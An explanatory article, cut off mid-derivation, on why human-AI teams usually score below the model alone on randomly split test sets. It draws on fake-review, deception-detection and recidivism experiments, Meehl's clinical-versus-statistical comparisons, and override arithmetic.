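# Why people working with an AI model often score below the model alone on standard test sets

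## The comparison: people alone, the model alone, and people with the model

In human-AI decision making, a machine-learning model gives a person advice on a case and the person makes the final decision. A judge may see a risk score before setting bail, or a doctor may see a suggested diagnosis before choosing a treatment. Researchers have found in many tasks that people with a model's advice do better than people without it, but worse than the model alone. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) reports an experiment in which people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Without help, they were right 51.1 percent of the time, about as often as by guessing. A simple text classifier was right 87.0 percent of the time. People who saw the classifier's answer and a statement of its accuracy were right 74.6 percent of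 the time. The advice raised their accuracy by more than 23 percentage points, and copying it every time would have added another 12.

### The three scores and the usual experiment

Studies of this kind report one score for people alone, one for the model alone and one for the human-AI team, in which a person receives the model's advice on a case and makes the final decision. Researchers randomly split a dataset of past cases with known answers, fit the model to the larger part and hold back the rest as a test set. They then recruit people, often through a crowdsourcing site, and show each person some of the held-back cases. Some participants see only the case. Others also see the model's answer, perhaps with an explanation such as highlighted words, and are free to ignore it. Lai and Tan, for example, held back 320 of 1,600 reviews and gave each participant 20 of those to judge.

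Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, call a design concurrent when the person sees the advice together with the case. In a sequential design, the person commits to an answer, sees the advice and then answers again. Researchers can then see whether the advice changed anyone's mind, but people may cling to their first guess, and in many real decisions they don't answer before seeing the advice.

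In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues collected the three scores from earlier studies in which the model's advice came with automatic explanations. The table shows three of the tasks that were scored by plain accuracy, with the two differences calculated.

| Task | People alone | Model alone | Team | Team minus people | Team minus model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
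| Fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% | +23.5 | −12.4 |
| Income category | 65% | 75% | 73% | +8 | −2 |
| Nutrition prediction | 46% | 75% | 74% | +28 | −1 |

The ordering holds across measures. When the task was estimating house prices, the average error was $331,000 for people alone, $232,000 for people with the model, and $200,000 for the model alone. When a paper contained several experiments, Bansal and colleagues chose the one with the closest human and model scores, so their selection does not exaggerate the model's lead. People with the model scored below the model alone by between 1 point, on nutrition, and 12 points, on the hotel reviews.

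### Augmentation and complementary performance

Every team in the table achieved augmentation, which requires only that the team beat the person alone. None achieved complementary performance, which some papers call synergy or complementarity and which requires the team to beat both the person alone and the model alone.

Bansal and colleagues argue for the stricter standard, that people with the model should outscore the model alone. In the studies they reviewed, removing the person would have improved accuracy. But accuracy is often not the only concern. Lai and Tan cite a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that a risk score should not determine the severity of a sentence, and that judges must know the limits of such tools. When a person has to make the decision, the useful comparison is between that person with and without the model's advice, and scoring higher with it is a real benefit.

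*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes two thresholds of model capability, one at which advice starts to improve a person's decisions and one at which the model does better without the person. Complementary performance is possible only if the threshold for helping is lower than the threshold for replacing. In this analysis, the range between them shrinks as the overlap between person and model grows. When the overlap is large, weak advice does harm because people lose more by misusing it than they gain from it.

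### Why a random split favors the model

Randomly splitting a dataset into training and test parts is standard practice in machine learning. It exposes a model that has only memorized its training cases, because such a model does badly on cases it has not seen. But a random split also means that, apart from sampling noise, any regularity in the training part will hold in the test part, including regularities that are accidents of how the data was collected.

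The word "Chicago" is an example from the hotel reviews. All 20 hotels were in Chicago, and the researchers had crowdworkers write the fake reviews by imagining a stay. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) explains that people who imagine a visit tend to name the city, while actual guests mention specific places. A classifier can therefore use the word as a clue, and it works just as well on the held-back reviews because they come from the same pool of writers and the same hotels. The word would not help the classifier with reviews of hotels in Boston.

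Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, describe the random split as a best-case scenario for AI. Test cases from such a split are in-distribution, meaning they come from the same population as the training data. Models often lose accuracy on out-of-distribution cases, which come from a different population, such as defendants younger than any in the training data. Liu and colleagues expected people to lose less, because a person may notice that a pattern no longer makes sense. If so, a random split makes it harder for the team to beat the model, both by raising the model's score and by leaving fewer mistakes for the person to catch. The model's advantage follows from how the split works, but how people handle unfamiliar cases has to be tested, and Liu and colleagues ran experiments to find out.

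Populations change outside the laboratory. Recht (2025) notes in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems because accuracy decays, while medical risk assessments may stay fixed for decades even though they become ineffective within years. A test score from a random split therefore measures only how well the model does on more cases of the kind it learned from.

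### Tasks where people define the right answer, and tasks where events do

The model's lead over people depends on both the random split and where the right answers come from. A random split alone cannot put the model ahead. For example, people and the model would both score near 100 percent on clear photographs of cats and dogs, even with a random split.

Lai and colleagues distinguish two uses of machine learning. In what they call the emulating mode, people define the right answer. For example, crowdworkers label the objects in photographs, and engineers train a model to reproduce the labels. In the discovering mode, outside events or social processes determine the answer, such as whether a defendant commits a crime while on bail or whether the writer of a review ever stayed at the hotel. People can't work out these answers just by examining the case more closely, and a model may detect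 patterns that people overlook or would find counterintuitive.

Complementary performance is an awkward idea in the emulating mode. Liu and colleagues point out that if human judgment defines the truth, human accuracy is 100 percent by definition, and "improving" an individual means moving them toward the majority of a few annotators. The difference between emulating and discovering is a matter of degree, though. A novice may learn something new from a model that emulates experts, and judging the tone of an English review may be hard for someone still learning the language, even if it is easy for a native speaker.

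People alone usually score lowest, people with the model score higher, and the model alone scores highest, but how far this ordering generalizes depends partly on the choice of task. People need little help with tasks they already do well, so researchers who want to study advice choose tasks that people find hard, and those lie mostly toward the discovering end. Choosing such tasks makes it much more likely that the model will outperform people alone, which the ordering requires.

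### Counting overrides

On tasks with two possible answers, a team gains or loses against its model only when it overrides the model's advice, meaning that its final decision differs from that advice. Overriding wrong advice always gives a right decision, and overriding correct advice always gives a wrong one. Every case falls into one cell of this table, which uses Liu and colleagues' terms for the two kinds of mistake.

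| | Model is right | Model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person follows the advice | Right decision | Wrong decision (overtrust) |
| Person overrides the advice | Wrong decision (undertrust) | Right decision |

Schoeffer and colleagues write the two accuracies as sums of these cells, each cell being a share of all cases:

- model accuracy = correct advice followed + wrong overrides
- team accuracy = correct advice followed + right overrides

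Subtracting the upper line from the lower gives the accuracy gain, which is the team's accuracy minus the model's:

- accuracy gain = right overrides − wrong overrides

People working with a model score higher than the model alone only if more than half of their overrides of its answers are right. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove a version of this rule in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* and call the condition Human Correction. They assume that the model is more accurate than the person and that when the two agree, their shared answer is always the final one. Under these assumptions, the condition is necessary and sufficient for synergy, meaning that the team is more accurate than either the person or the model alone.

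When a question has three or more possible answers, a person who overrides the model can also replace one wrong answer with another, which leaves the score unchanged. So for people with the model to score higher than the model alone, the overrides that correct an error only have to outnumber those that discard a correct answer.

The formula for the gain does not include overtrust, because a person who follows wrong advice misses a chance to beat the model but only makes the same error the model would have made alone. When a team scores below its model on a two-answer task, the whole shortfall comes from people rejecting correct advice. In the hotel-review experiment, wrong overrides exceeded right ones by 12.4 per 100 decisions.

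The formula also limits the gain to the model's error rate, because right overrides can occur only where the model is wrong. This limit is the team's headroom, which is 13 points for a model that is right 87 percent of the time. The possible loss is much larger, up to 87 points, because people could overturn any of the model's correct answers. A person who overrode a tenth of this model's advice at random would be right in 13 percent of the overrides and would lower accuracy by 7.4 points.

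How often people follow a model is therefore a poor measure of how well they do with it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which the model is right in two thirds of cases and people follow it in two thirds of cases. The team is right every time if people override only the model's mistakes, but in only one third of cases if they override only its correct advice.

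### A worked example

Suppose that the model is right 87 percent of the time and the person, working alone, 60 percent. Suppose too that their errors are independent, so that the person is no more likely to fail on the cases the model gets wrong than on any others. The shares of all cases are then:

- both right: 0.87 × 0.60 = 0.522
- only the model right: 0.87 × 0.40 = 0.348
- only the person right: 0.13 × 0.60 = 0.078
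- both wrong: 0.13 × 0.40 = 0.052

The person and the model disagree in 0.348 + 0.078 = 0.426 of cases. Exactly one of them is right in each, and it is the model in 0.348 / 0.426, or about 82 percent. If the person always overrides the model when they disagree, the overrides are right 18 percent of the time and the team's accuracy falls to 60 percent. If the person always knew which of them was right, the team would reach 94.8 percent. It would still miss the 5.2 percent of cases in which both are wrong, because nothing prompts an override.

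Settling each disagreement by a coin toss gives 73.5 percent, halfway between the person's accuracy and the model's. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) derives this as a general result for two-answer tasks, where a fair coin yields the average of the two accuracies however the errors are related. The same algebra covers a biased coin. If the person prevails in a random third of the disagreements, the team loses a third of the gap between model and person, here 9 of 27 points, and scores 78 percent. So a team will score above the person and below the model when people give some weight to their own opinion but cannot tell in which disagreements it is better. Explaining this usual ordering therefore requires no special account of human irrationality.

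The assumption that the person and the model make errors independently is generous to the team. Bansal and colleagues note that a weaker partner with independent errors may still be valuable for spotting mistakes, though the benefit is harder to observe when the accuracies are far apart. If the same cases are hard for both, the person is less likely to be right when they disagree. Guo and colleagues give the share of cases in which both are wrong as the product of the two error rates plus a term that grows with the correlation between the errors. With a correlation of 0.2 in the example above, that share rises from 5.2 to about 8.5 percent, and the model is right in about 87 percent of disagreements instead of 82. If the person also fails on every case that the model gets wrong, overriding the model never helps, and the person can do no better than agree with it. Bansal and colleagues suspected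 that something close to this had happened in some of the earlier studies, where the models were much more accurate than the people.

### Meehl and the broken leg

Researchers were comparing human judgment with formulas long before machine learning. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois prisoners on 21 yes-or-no factors and used the total to predict who would violate parole. Of the men his score marked as safe, 86 percent kept to their terms. For two prison psychiatrists, the figures were 85 and 80 percent. The psychologist Paul Meehl gathered this and about a dozen other comparisons in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) to ask whether a clinician or a statistical rule predicts better when both have the same data and there are few possible outcomes. He found that the rule was seldom worse than the clinician and often better.

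Later reviews support his conclusion. Recht summarizes one by Grove and colleagues (2000), which covered 136 predictions. Mechanical rules led by about five points or more in 46 percent of them, the two sides were within about five points of each other in 48 percent, and clinicians had a substantial lead in less than 6 percent. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) compiled 48 predictions and found that 52 percent favored statistics and 10 percent favored clinicians. These reviews compare people against formulas and do not measure how people perform after seeing the formula's answer.

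Recht argues that the result holds almost by definition if future cases resemble past ones and everyone agrees to score by averages. When cases are grouped by their recorded features, nothing recorded distinguishes the cases within a group, so the most accurate rule is to predict the group's more common outcome for every member. If 70 percent of defendants with a certain record commit no offense, predicting "no offense" for all of them is right 70 percent of the time. An assessor who predicts an offense for 30 percent of them to match the known rate, but has no further information about which 30 percent, is right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent of cases. Accuracy falls by 12 points because the assessor overrides the rule in 30 percent of cases and is right in only 30 percent of those overrides. A random split meets Recht's condition that future cases resemble past ones, because it keeps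 the rates in each group about the same in the training and test data.

To beat the rule, the assessor must know something that the recorded features leave out. Meehl's example was a Professor Glotz, who goes to the movies on 90 percent of Fridays but has a broken leg this Friday. An actuarial table built on past Fridays still gives 90 percent, but anyone who has seen the cast will put the chance near zero. Meehl accepted that clinicians sometimes notice such things. He proposed counting how often they are right when they insist that a case is different, and ignoring them if the table still has the better record.

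Campagner and colleagues formalize the difference with two conditions. Their Broken Leg condition requires only that the person is sometimes right where the algorithm is wrong, while Human Correction requires that overrides be right more than half the time. A clinician who overrides the algorithm four times and is right once meets the first condition but not the second, and makes the team less accurate than the algorithm alone.

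Experiments with a random split give people little chance to use information the model lacks, since they usually see the same record or text that the model received. The hotel reviews were slightly less restrictive because Lai and Tan's classifier counted words and ignored their order, so a reader could in principle have caught an implausible story that the word counts missed. Readers working without advice were right 51.1 percent of the time, which suggests that they rarely did.

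## Fake hotel reviews: a model at 87 percent and people near chance

Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, posted in 2018, measured how much different kinds of help from a classifier improved people's accuracy. Some participants had no help, some saw only an explanation, and others saw the classifier's answer, either alone or with additional information. No group reached the classifier's accuracy of 87 percent.

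### The reviews and the classifier

The reviews came from earlier research. For *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (2011), Ott, Choi and colleagues took 400 five-star reviews of 20 popular Chicago hotels from the travel site TripAdvisor. They bought 400 fake ones for a dollar each on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. They asked each writer to imagine working in the hotel's marketing department for a boss who wanted a realistic, flattering customer review. A 2013 extension added 400 fake negative reviews from Mechanical Turk and 400 genuine negative ones. The genuine ones came from six travel and review sites, according to *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* (2021).

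Ott and colleagues asked three student volunteers to judge 160 of the positive reviews, half of them fake. The students were right 61.9, 56.9 and 53.1 percent of the time, and only the first did significantly better than guessing. All three tended to believe what they read, and one called fewer than 12 percent of the reviews fake.

Lai and Tan trained a linear support vector machine on 80 percent of these reviews and held back the rest. This kind of classifier gives each word a positive or negative weight and labels a review "genuine" or "fake" based on the sum of its words' weights. The researchers recruited 80 Mechanical Turk workers for each of nine conditions. Each worker saw three practice reviews with the correct answers, then judged 20 of the held-back reviews for five cents each plus a 40 percent bonus for each correct answer. Every held-back review received five judgments in each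 condition.

### From no help to the model's answer

Three groups saw an explanation without the classifier's answer. The first saw two similar reviews from the training data, one marked genuine and one marked fake. The second saw the review's ten most heavily weighted words highlighted in one color. The third saw a heatmap of the same ten words, with darker shading for heavier weights. Neither the highlights nor the heatmap showed whether a word counted toward genuine or fake, because that could have given away the answer.

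| What people saw with the review | Accuracy | Accuracy gain over the model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% | −35.9 |
| Similar reviews, highlighted words or a heatmap | between 51.1% and 61.9% | −35.9 to −25.1 |
| The classifier's answer | 61.9% | −25.1 |
| The answer and similar reviews | 69.7% | −17.3 |
| The answer and a heatmap | 72.5% | −14.5 |
| The answer and a statement of its accuracy | 74.6% | −12.4 |

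Highlighted words and the heatmap each gave a small but statistically significant improvement over no help, but similar reviews did not. The improvement may have depended on the practice reviews. One participant, for example, noticed many highlighted uses of "my" in a fake practice review and looked for the same pattern afterward.

Seeing the classifier's answer raised people's accuracy by 10.8 points over no help. Adding one sentence that gave the classifier's accuracy, about 87 percent, raised it by another 12.7 points. This was the largest single step in the experiment, although the sentence gave people no information about the review, only a reason to copy the answer more often. Adding a heatmap to the answer instead raised accuracy by 10.6 points.

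People who saw the classifier's answer with a heatmap followed it in 78.7 percent of cases and overrode it in 21.3 percent. They scored 14.5 points below the classifier, so their wrong overrides must have outnumbered their right ones by 14.5 per 100 cases, which means about 17.9 were wrong and 3.4 were right. About 16 percent of their overrides were therefore right, compared with 13 percent if they had overridden it at random.

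### Random highlights

In the ninth condition, people saw the classifier's answer with a heatmap that shaded words chosen at random. They followed the answer in 73.4 percent of cases, less often than people with the real heatmap but significantly more often than people who saw the answer alone.

Lai and Tan conclude from the difference between the two heatmaps that people also learned something from the real word weights. Another possibility is that the real heatmap simply looked more convincing. A rough check is to ask how accurate people would have been if they had followed the classifier equally often but had no skill in choosing when to override it. If they follow it in a share *f* of cases, the expected score is:

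- accuracy = 0.87 × *f* + 0.13 × (1 − *f*)

For the real heatmap, *f* is 0.787 and the formula gives 71.2 percent, 1.3 points below the actual score. Agreeing with the classifier more often can therefore account for nearly all of the improvement over seeing the answer alone. For the random heatmap, the formula gives 67.3 percent, still more than 5 points above the score with the answer alone. So an explanation can raise accuracy without helping anyone understand the case, as long as the model is much more accurate than the person. If the model were less accurate than the person, the same increase in agreement would lower accuracy.

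People's responses to statements about accuracy also had little to do with the numbers. Lai and Tan falsely told other groups that the classifier was right about 70, 60 or 50 percent of the time. Even people who read "50 percent" followed it more often than people who were told nothing about its accuracy. When the message added that this meant being right 5 times out of 10, people followed the classifier about 10 percentage points less often. Their own accuracy fell by about 7 points, because the classifier's actual accuracy had not changed.

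### Teaching people the model's patterns

Lai and colleagues tested whether people would do better if they studied the classifier's patterns before the test. They ran three experiments with 480 participants each, using the same reviews and a similar classifier that was right 86.3 percent of the time. Some tutorials listed rules from research on these reviews, for example that genuine reviews say more about the room and location while fake ones use more superlatives. In others, people judged ten training reviews and saw the correct answer after each one, with the important words colored green for genuine and red for fake.

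People who took a tutorial and had no further help were right about 60 percent of the time. Examples chosen by an algorithm to cover the most important words worked no better than examples chosen at random. Interviews with 16 engineering students suggest why the tutorials did so little. All 12 students who studied examples were confused about why particular words meant a review was genuine or fake, and seven of them resorted to memorizing or matching words (one said, "I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive").

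In the second experiment, everyone took a tutorial and most participants also had help during the test. Highlights in a single color made no significant difference to accuracy. Green and red highlights raised it to about 70 percent, and showing the classifier's answer as well did not raise it significantly further. This is probably because the classifier adds up the same word weights that the colors show, so a reader can often guess its answer by checking whether red or green dominates.

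Of the 320 people who saw colored highlights, 26 scored higher than the classifier on the 20 reviews they judged. Only 2 of the 480 people in the first experiment had done so. Lai and colleagues see this as a sign that people and models together could outperform models alone. But each person judged only 20 reviews, so some of the 26 may have been lucky.

The third experiment compared highlights from the simple classifier with highlights from BERT, a neural network that uses the context of each word. BERT was more accurate than the classifier, at 90.9 percent, but people did worse with its highlights than with the classifier's, with or without a tutorial. The gap between people and the model was therefore wider with BERT.

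### Judges who could overrule a lie detector

Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020), in *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, studied lies about future plans. They asked people online to describe their most important activity outside work in the coming week. Truth-tellers described their own plans, while each liar received another participant's activity, such as a brother's wedding, and had to present it convincingly as their own. The researchers collected 1,640 statements and used 80 percent of them to train a classifier based on how often words from various categories appeared. The classifier correctly judged 69 percent of the remaining statements.

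They then recruited 586 judges, who each rated five of the held-back statements on a slider from 0 (truthful) to 100 (deceptive) and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. For one group, the slider started at the midpoint, with no information from the model. For the other two, it started at the model's estimate, and one group could move it anywhere while the other could move it by at most 10 points. The researchers averaged about three ratings per statement before scoring them.

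| | Accuracy | Lies identified | True statements identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges alone | 50% | 24% | 78% |
| Judges free to overrule the model | 51% | 25% | 76% |
| Judges limited to 10 points | 67% | 60% | 74% |
| Model alone | 69% | 76% | 60% |

Judges who were free to overrule the model lost its entire advantage. They tended to move the slider toward "truthful", and moved it further for lies than for true statements. On the 310 statements for which the paper compares their verdicts with the model's, the judges reversed the model's verdict 165 times and were right 51 times, or 31 percent. The model was wrong on 31 percent of all 310 statements, so the judges would have done as well by choosing at random which verdicts to reverse.

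Under the 10-point limit, judges could reverse the model only when it was uncertain, with an estimate close to the midpoint. They did so 51 times and were right 23 times, or 45 percent, so they did not improve on the model's uncertain answers. The final two-point difference between these judges and the model is too small to distinguish from chance.

Kleinberg and Verschuere had hoped people would notice implausible details that the classifier could not, such as a plan to take the London Underground from Stansted Airport, which has no Underground station. They acknowledge that the judges may have known too little about strangers' plans to spot such errors.

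Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) used a simulated lie detector in a later experiment with 373 participants, reported in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*. They knew which statements were true, so they could generate predictions that were right 89 percent of the time for one group and 54 percent for another. They told participants which accuracy to expect. They scored the results by the chance that a random true statement gets a more truthful rating than a random lie, so guessing scores 0.50. The accurate detector scored 0.90 alone, and people using it scored 0.76. The weak detector scored 0.54 alone, and people using it scored 0.57, a difference that was not statistically significant.

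People mainly corrected "deceptive" ratings. They moved the accurate detector's "deceptive" ratings an average of 17 points toward truthful on a 100-point scale, but moved its "truthful" ratings only about 3 points toward deceptive. Across both detectors, people made larger corrections to "deceptive" ratings when the detector was more confident, but not to "truthful" ratings. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people overestimate their ability to detect lies, assume honesty by default and are reluctant to call someone a liar.

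### Whether the classifier detects deception

Guests wrote the genuine hotel reviews and paid workers wrote the fake ones, so a classifier could score well by telling the two groups of writers apart, without detecting anything that lies have in common. Kleinberg and Verschuere raise this objection and note that scores on hotel reviews are unusually high compared with the 64 to 80 percent accuracy that automated methods usually reach in detecting deception. They also describe a hotel-review experiment by Harris (2019) in which the best model scored 94.9 percent, leaving people little room to improve on it, and people with a model's advice scored 95.1 percent.

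Ott and colleagues matched the lengths of genuine and fake reviews and left out first-time TripAdvisor reviewers, who were more likely to have posted fakes. These steps made the labels more reliable, but the two kinds of review still came from different sources and from people with different knowledge of the hotel.

Soldner, Kleinberg and Johnson (2022), in *Confounds and overestimations in fake review detection*, measured how much such differences can matter. They had smartphone owners write honest or dishonest reviews of their own phones, and had other people write fake reviews of phones they had never owned. They also collected Amazon reviews from verified buyers, matched as far as possible by phone and rating. They trained classifiers on different pairings of genuine and fake reviews. Each range below covers positive and negative reviews.

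| Genuine reviews | Fake reviews | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Owners in the study | Owners in the study | 60–70% |
| Owners in the study | Non-owners in the study | 66–74% |
| Amazon buyers | Owners in the study | 84–87% |
| Amazon buyers | Non-owners in the study | about 88% |

The last pairing has the same structure as the hotel data, and the score is almost the same as Lai and Tan's 87 percent. When only honesty differed, accuracy was 18 to 28 points lower. The classifier could also tell participants' honest reviews from Amazon reviews almost as well as it could their fakes. The experiment shows that a dataset built like the hotel data can produce a score near 87 percent when honesty itself is much harder to detect. It does not show how much of the hotel classifier's score comes from the source of the reviews, because the products and classifiers differed and some of the Amazon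 reviews may have been fake.

The classifier's 87 percent is a poor guide to how well it would do on a real review site. In *UNIDECOR* (2023), Velutharambath and Klinger combined 14 English deception datasets, including the hotel reviews, and found that classifiers trained on one had limited success on others. *Modeling Review Spam Using Temporal Patterns and Co-bursting Behaviors* (2016) cites earlier evidence that fake reviews written by crowdworkers do not resemble those posted on review sites.

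A stronger version of the objection is that text contains no reliable signs of deception. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, collected arguments from people who did or did not believe what they were arguing. Several kinds of model, including large language models, scored close to chance on these texts, though some did well on older datasets. But arguing for a claim one doesn't believe is only one kind of deception, and the 60 to 70 percent that Soldner and colleagues found for phone owners suggests that text does contain weak signs of some lies.

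The objection therefore casts doubt on the size of the hotel classifier's 36-point lead over unaided readers, but it does not explain why people with advice fell short of the model. Kleinberg and Verschuere recruited truth-tellers and liars from the same website and gave them the same writing task, although the liars still had less knowledge of the plans they described. Loconte and colleagues' invented detector used no clues from the text, yet people who knew it was 89 percent accurate still made its ratings worse.

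## Recidivism and biographies: a random split compared with shifted data

In the hotel-review experiments, the test cases came from the same pool as the training data. To see how much the model's lead depends on that, Liu and colleagues gave each participant ten cases similar to the training data and ten from a group absent from the training data. On the similar cases, people scored below the model in every task. On the other cases the gap was smaller, and in one task it disappeared, but no group of participants beat the model by a statistically significant margin.

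### Three datasets, split by age or length

Two of the three tasks are about defendants. The first uses ICPSR, a US Department of Justice dataset on people arrested between 1990 and 2009. Participants predicted whether a defendant released before trial would violate the terms of release by getting arrested again or failing to appear in court. The second uses COMPAS, which became well known through a 2016 article on biased risk scores by the news organization ProPublica. Participants predicted whether a defendant would offend again within two years. In both tasks, they saw seven facts about each defendant, including age, race and criminal record.

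The third task uses BIOS, a set of short web biographies. Participants had to say whether each person was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor. Liu and colleagues chose these five professions because a classifier trained on all 29 in the dataset tended to confuse them. After cleaning, the two recidivism datasets held 40,551 and 7,214 defendants, and BIOS held 205,360 biographies.

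To create unfamiliar cases, Liu and colleagues divided each dataset by a single attribute and trained the model on one side only. The ICPSR model learned from defendants aged 25 or over, so younger defendants were out-of-distribution. The cutoff was 26 years in COMPAS and 281 characters in BIOS, where the shorter biographies were out-of-distribution. They used 70 percent of the cases on the training side to train the model, 10 percent to tune its settings and 20 percent as the equivalent of the test set in an ordinary random split.

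The test cases were split equally among the possible outcomes, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time in the defendant tasks. Each model was a linear support vector machine, like the hotel-review classifier. Liu and colleagues preferred linear models partly because they are easier to explain and because earlier work had found that people do better with explanations from simple models.

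The researchers recruited 1,296 Mechanical Turk workers for each task and assigned 216 to each of six conditions. The test pool had 180 in-distribution and 180 out-of-distribution cases, so each case received about 12 judgments per condition.

In three of the six conditions, people saw nothing from the model during the test. One of these groups had no help at any point, and the other two had first practiced on five or six examples that came with the model's answers and explanations. Their results show how well people do alone, with or without training. The other three groups, which are human-AI teams in the strict sense, saw the model's answer to each test case, along with highlights of the words or facts behind it. One of these groups could also edit the case and watch the answer change.

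### People alone against the model alone

The table gives scores for the group with no help. The model's scores are for the cases this group saw and are within 1.2 points of its accuracy on the full pool.

| Task and cases | People alone | Model alone | People minus model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICPSR, in-distribution | 60.9% | 68.4% | −7.5 |
| ICPSR, out-of-distribution | 55.9% | 55.0% | +0.9 |
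| COMPAS, in-distribution | 60.0% | 65.5% | −5.5 |
| COMPAS, out-of-distribution | 54.5% | 56.1% | −1.6 |
| BIOS, in-distribution | 63.5% | 84.1% | −20.6 |
| BIOS, out-of-distribution | 68.4% | 76.6% | −8.2 |

The model lost accuracy on unfamiliar cases in all three tasks, by 13.4 points in ICPSR, 9.4 in COMPAS and 7.5 in BIOS. People alone also lost accuracy in the two defendant tasks, by 5.0 points in ICPSR and 5.5 in COMPAS. Younger defendants were harder for both the model and people to predict, and the gap between the model and people narrowed because the model's accuracy fell further. In BIOS, people alone did 4.9 points better on the short biographies than on the long ones.

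The ICPSR model was wrong about 45 percent of the younger defendants, but a team may have been unable to correct many of those errors. To protect privacy, Liu and colleagues kept only defendants who shared all seven recorded facts with at least two others in the dataset. When defendants with identical records had different outcomes, no rule based on those facts could predict every outcome correctly. Participants saw the same seven facts as the model, so they had no extra information like Meehl's broken leg. In the pilot interviews, participants complained that the ICPSR profiles left out crucial information, but they thought a biography usually contained enough to identify a profession.

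### In-distribution: below the model in every condition

On in-distribution cases, accuracy gain was significantly negative in all six conditions of all three tasks. In the three conditions without advice, this means only that people alone were less accurate than the model. In the other three, people worked with the model's advice, and these teams were also less accurate than the model alone in every task, as in the earlier experiments with random splits.

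In BIOS, every group that saw the model's answers was significantly more accurate on in-distribution cases than every group that did not. In the defendant tasks, ICPSR and COMPAS, no two conditions differed significantly. Each condition produced 2,160 in-distribution answers, so an improvement of five points or more would probably have shown up, but a smaller one could have gone unnoticed. Copying the ICPSR model would have raised the accuracy of people working alone by 7.5 points. The usual ordering therefore held in BIOS but was not established for the defendant tasks.

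People in the defendant tasks could not tell the model's mistakes from its correct predictions. On in-distribution cases, they tended to agree slightly more often with wrong predictions than with right ones, although the difference was significant only for the ICPSR group that had the editable display in both training and test. In BIOS, by contrast, people agreed with correct predictions nearly 20 points more often than with wrong ones.

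Pilot interviews with 15 students suggest why people were so poor at spotting the model's mistakes in the defendant tasks. The students tended to reject a prediction when the reasons for it seemed counterintuitive. One overrode the model because it linked drug offenses to violating release terms, which seemed wrong for "a minor offense". Another asked why a violent offense should predict that a defendant would comply. Liu and colleagues suggest that defendants facing serious charges may be more careful because they have more to lose. Since a counterintuitive pattern can still hold in the data, people who override the model for this reason will reject correct predictions along with mistaken ones.

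### Out-of-distribution: a smaller gap and no significant gain

On out-of-distribution cases, some groups scored slightly above the model. The table shows the direction of the accuracy gain in each condition. "Static" means a fixed display of the model's answer and highlights, and "interactive" means people could also edit the case.

| Help in training | Help during the test | ICPSR | COMPAS | BIOS |
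|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Positive | Negative | Negative |
| Static | None | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| Interactive | None | Positive | Positive | Negative |
| Static | Static | Positive | Negative | Negative |
| Interactive | Static | Positive | Negative | Negative |
| Interactive | Interactive | Negative | Negative | Negative |

None of the five gains was statistically significant, while all six losses in BIOS were. Three of the gains, including the largest one in ICPSR, came from people who could not see the model's answers during the test, and only two came from people working with the model. Those two are weak evidence that advice and human judgment worked well together, because people with no help also scored slightly higher than the ICPSR model once its accuracy had fallen to 55 percent.

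The evidence that the gap narrowed is much stronger. In BIOS, accuracy gain was significantly less negative out-of-distribution than in-distribution in every condition. In ICPSR, the same was true in every condition except static training with no help during the test. The paper is inconsistent about COMPAS. According to its main text, the difference was significant in every condition, but according to a figure caption, it was not for people with no help.

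The gap can narrow even when people make worse decisions. In ICPSR, people's own accuracy was significantly lower on the younger defendants in five of the six conditions, although it was closer to the model's.

### Different reasons in different tasks

Liu and colleagues also measured how often people's answers matched the model's. In the conditions without advice, a match shows only that the person and the model reached the same answer independently. In the conditions with advice, it also reflects how far people followed the advice. The table compares agreement on out-of-distribution and in-distribution cases.

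| | ICPSR | COMPAS | BIOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement overall | Lower in all six conditions | Lower in four conditions | Slightly higher in most conditions |
| Agreement with correct predictions | Lower in five conditions | No significant difference | Higher in five conditions |
| Agreement with wrong predictions (overtrust) | Lower in all six conditions | Lower in three conditions | No significant difference in five conditions |

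In ICPSR, people agreed with the model about 10 points less often on younger defendants. They rejected more of its correct predictions, which lowered their accuracy relative to the model, but they also rejected more of its wrong predictions, which were more common for this group. Liu and colleagues therefore attribute most of the narrowing of the accuracy gap in ICPSR to lower overtrust. In COMPAS, they found a general drop in agreement but no clear signs that people had become better at recognizing correct predictions.

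The narrowing in BIOS had a different cause. People accepted more of the model's correct answers on short biographies, while their agreement with its wrong answers hardly changed. Liu and colleagues suggest that a longer text makes people more confident in their own reading and so more willing to overrule a correct prediction. If so, their confidence was misplaced, because people working alone were less accurate on the long biographies than on the short ones.

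Seeing the model's predictions also made people more likely to agree with the wrong ones. On the younger ICPSR defendants, people with no help agreed with wrong predictions significantly less often than any of the three groups that saw the predictions. So did people who had trained with the interactive display and then worked without advice. In both defendant tasks, only one group with visible advice agreed significantly more often with correct than with wrong out-of-distribution predictions. That group had interactive training and a static display during the test.

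### How much of the narrowing comes from a worse model

When a model gets worse, the gap shrinks even if people behave exactly as before. Suppose the model is right in a share *m* of two-answer cases, and people disagree with it in a share *r* of cases without any skill in choosing which. As in the heatmap calculation for the hotel reviews, people are then right and the model wrong in *r* × (1 − *m*) of all cases, while the model is right and people wrong in *r* × *m* of all cases. Subtracting the second share from the first gives:

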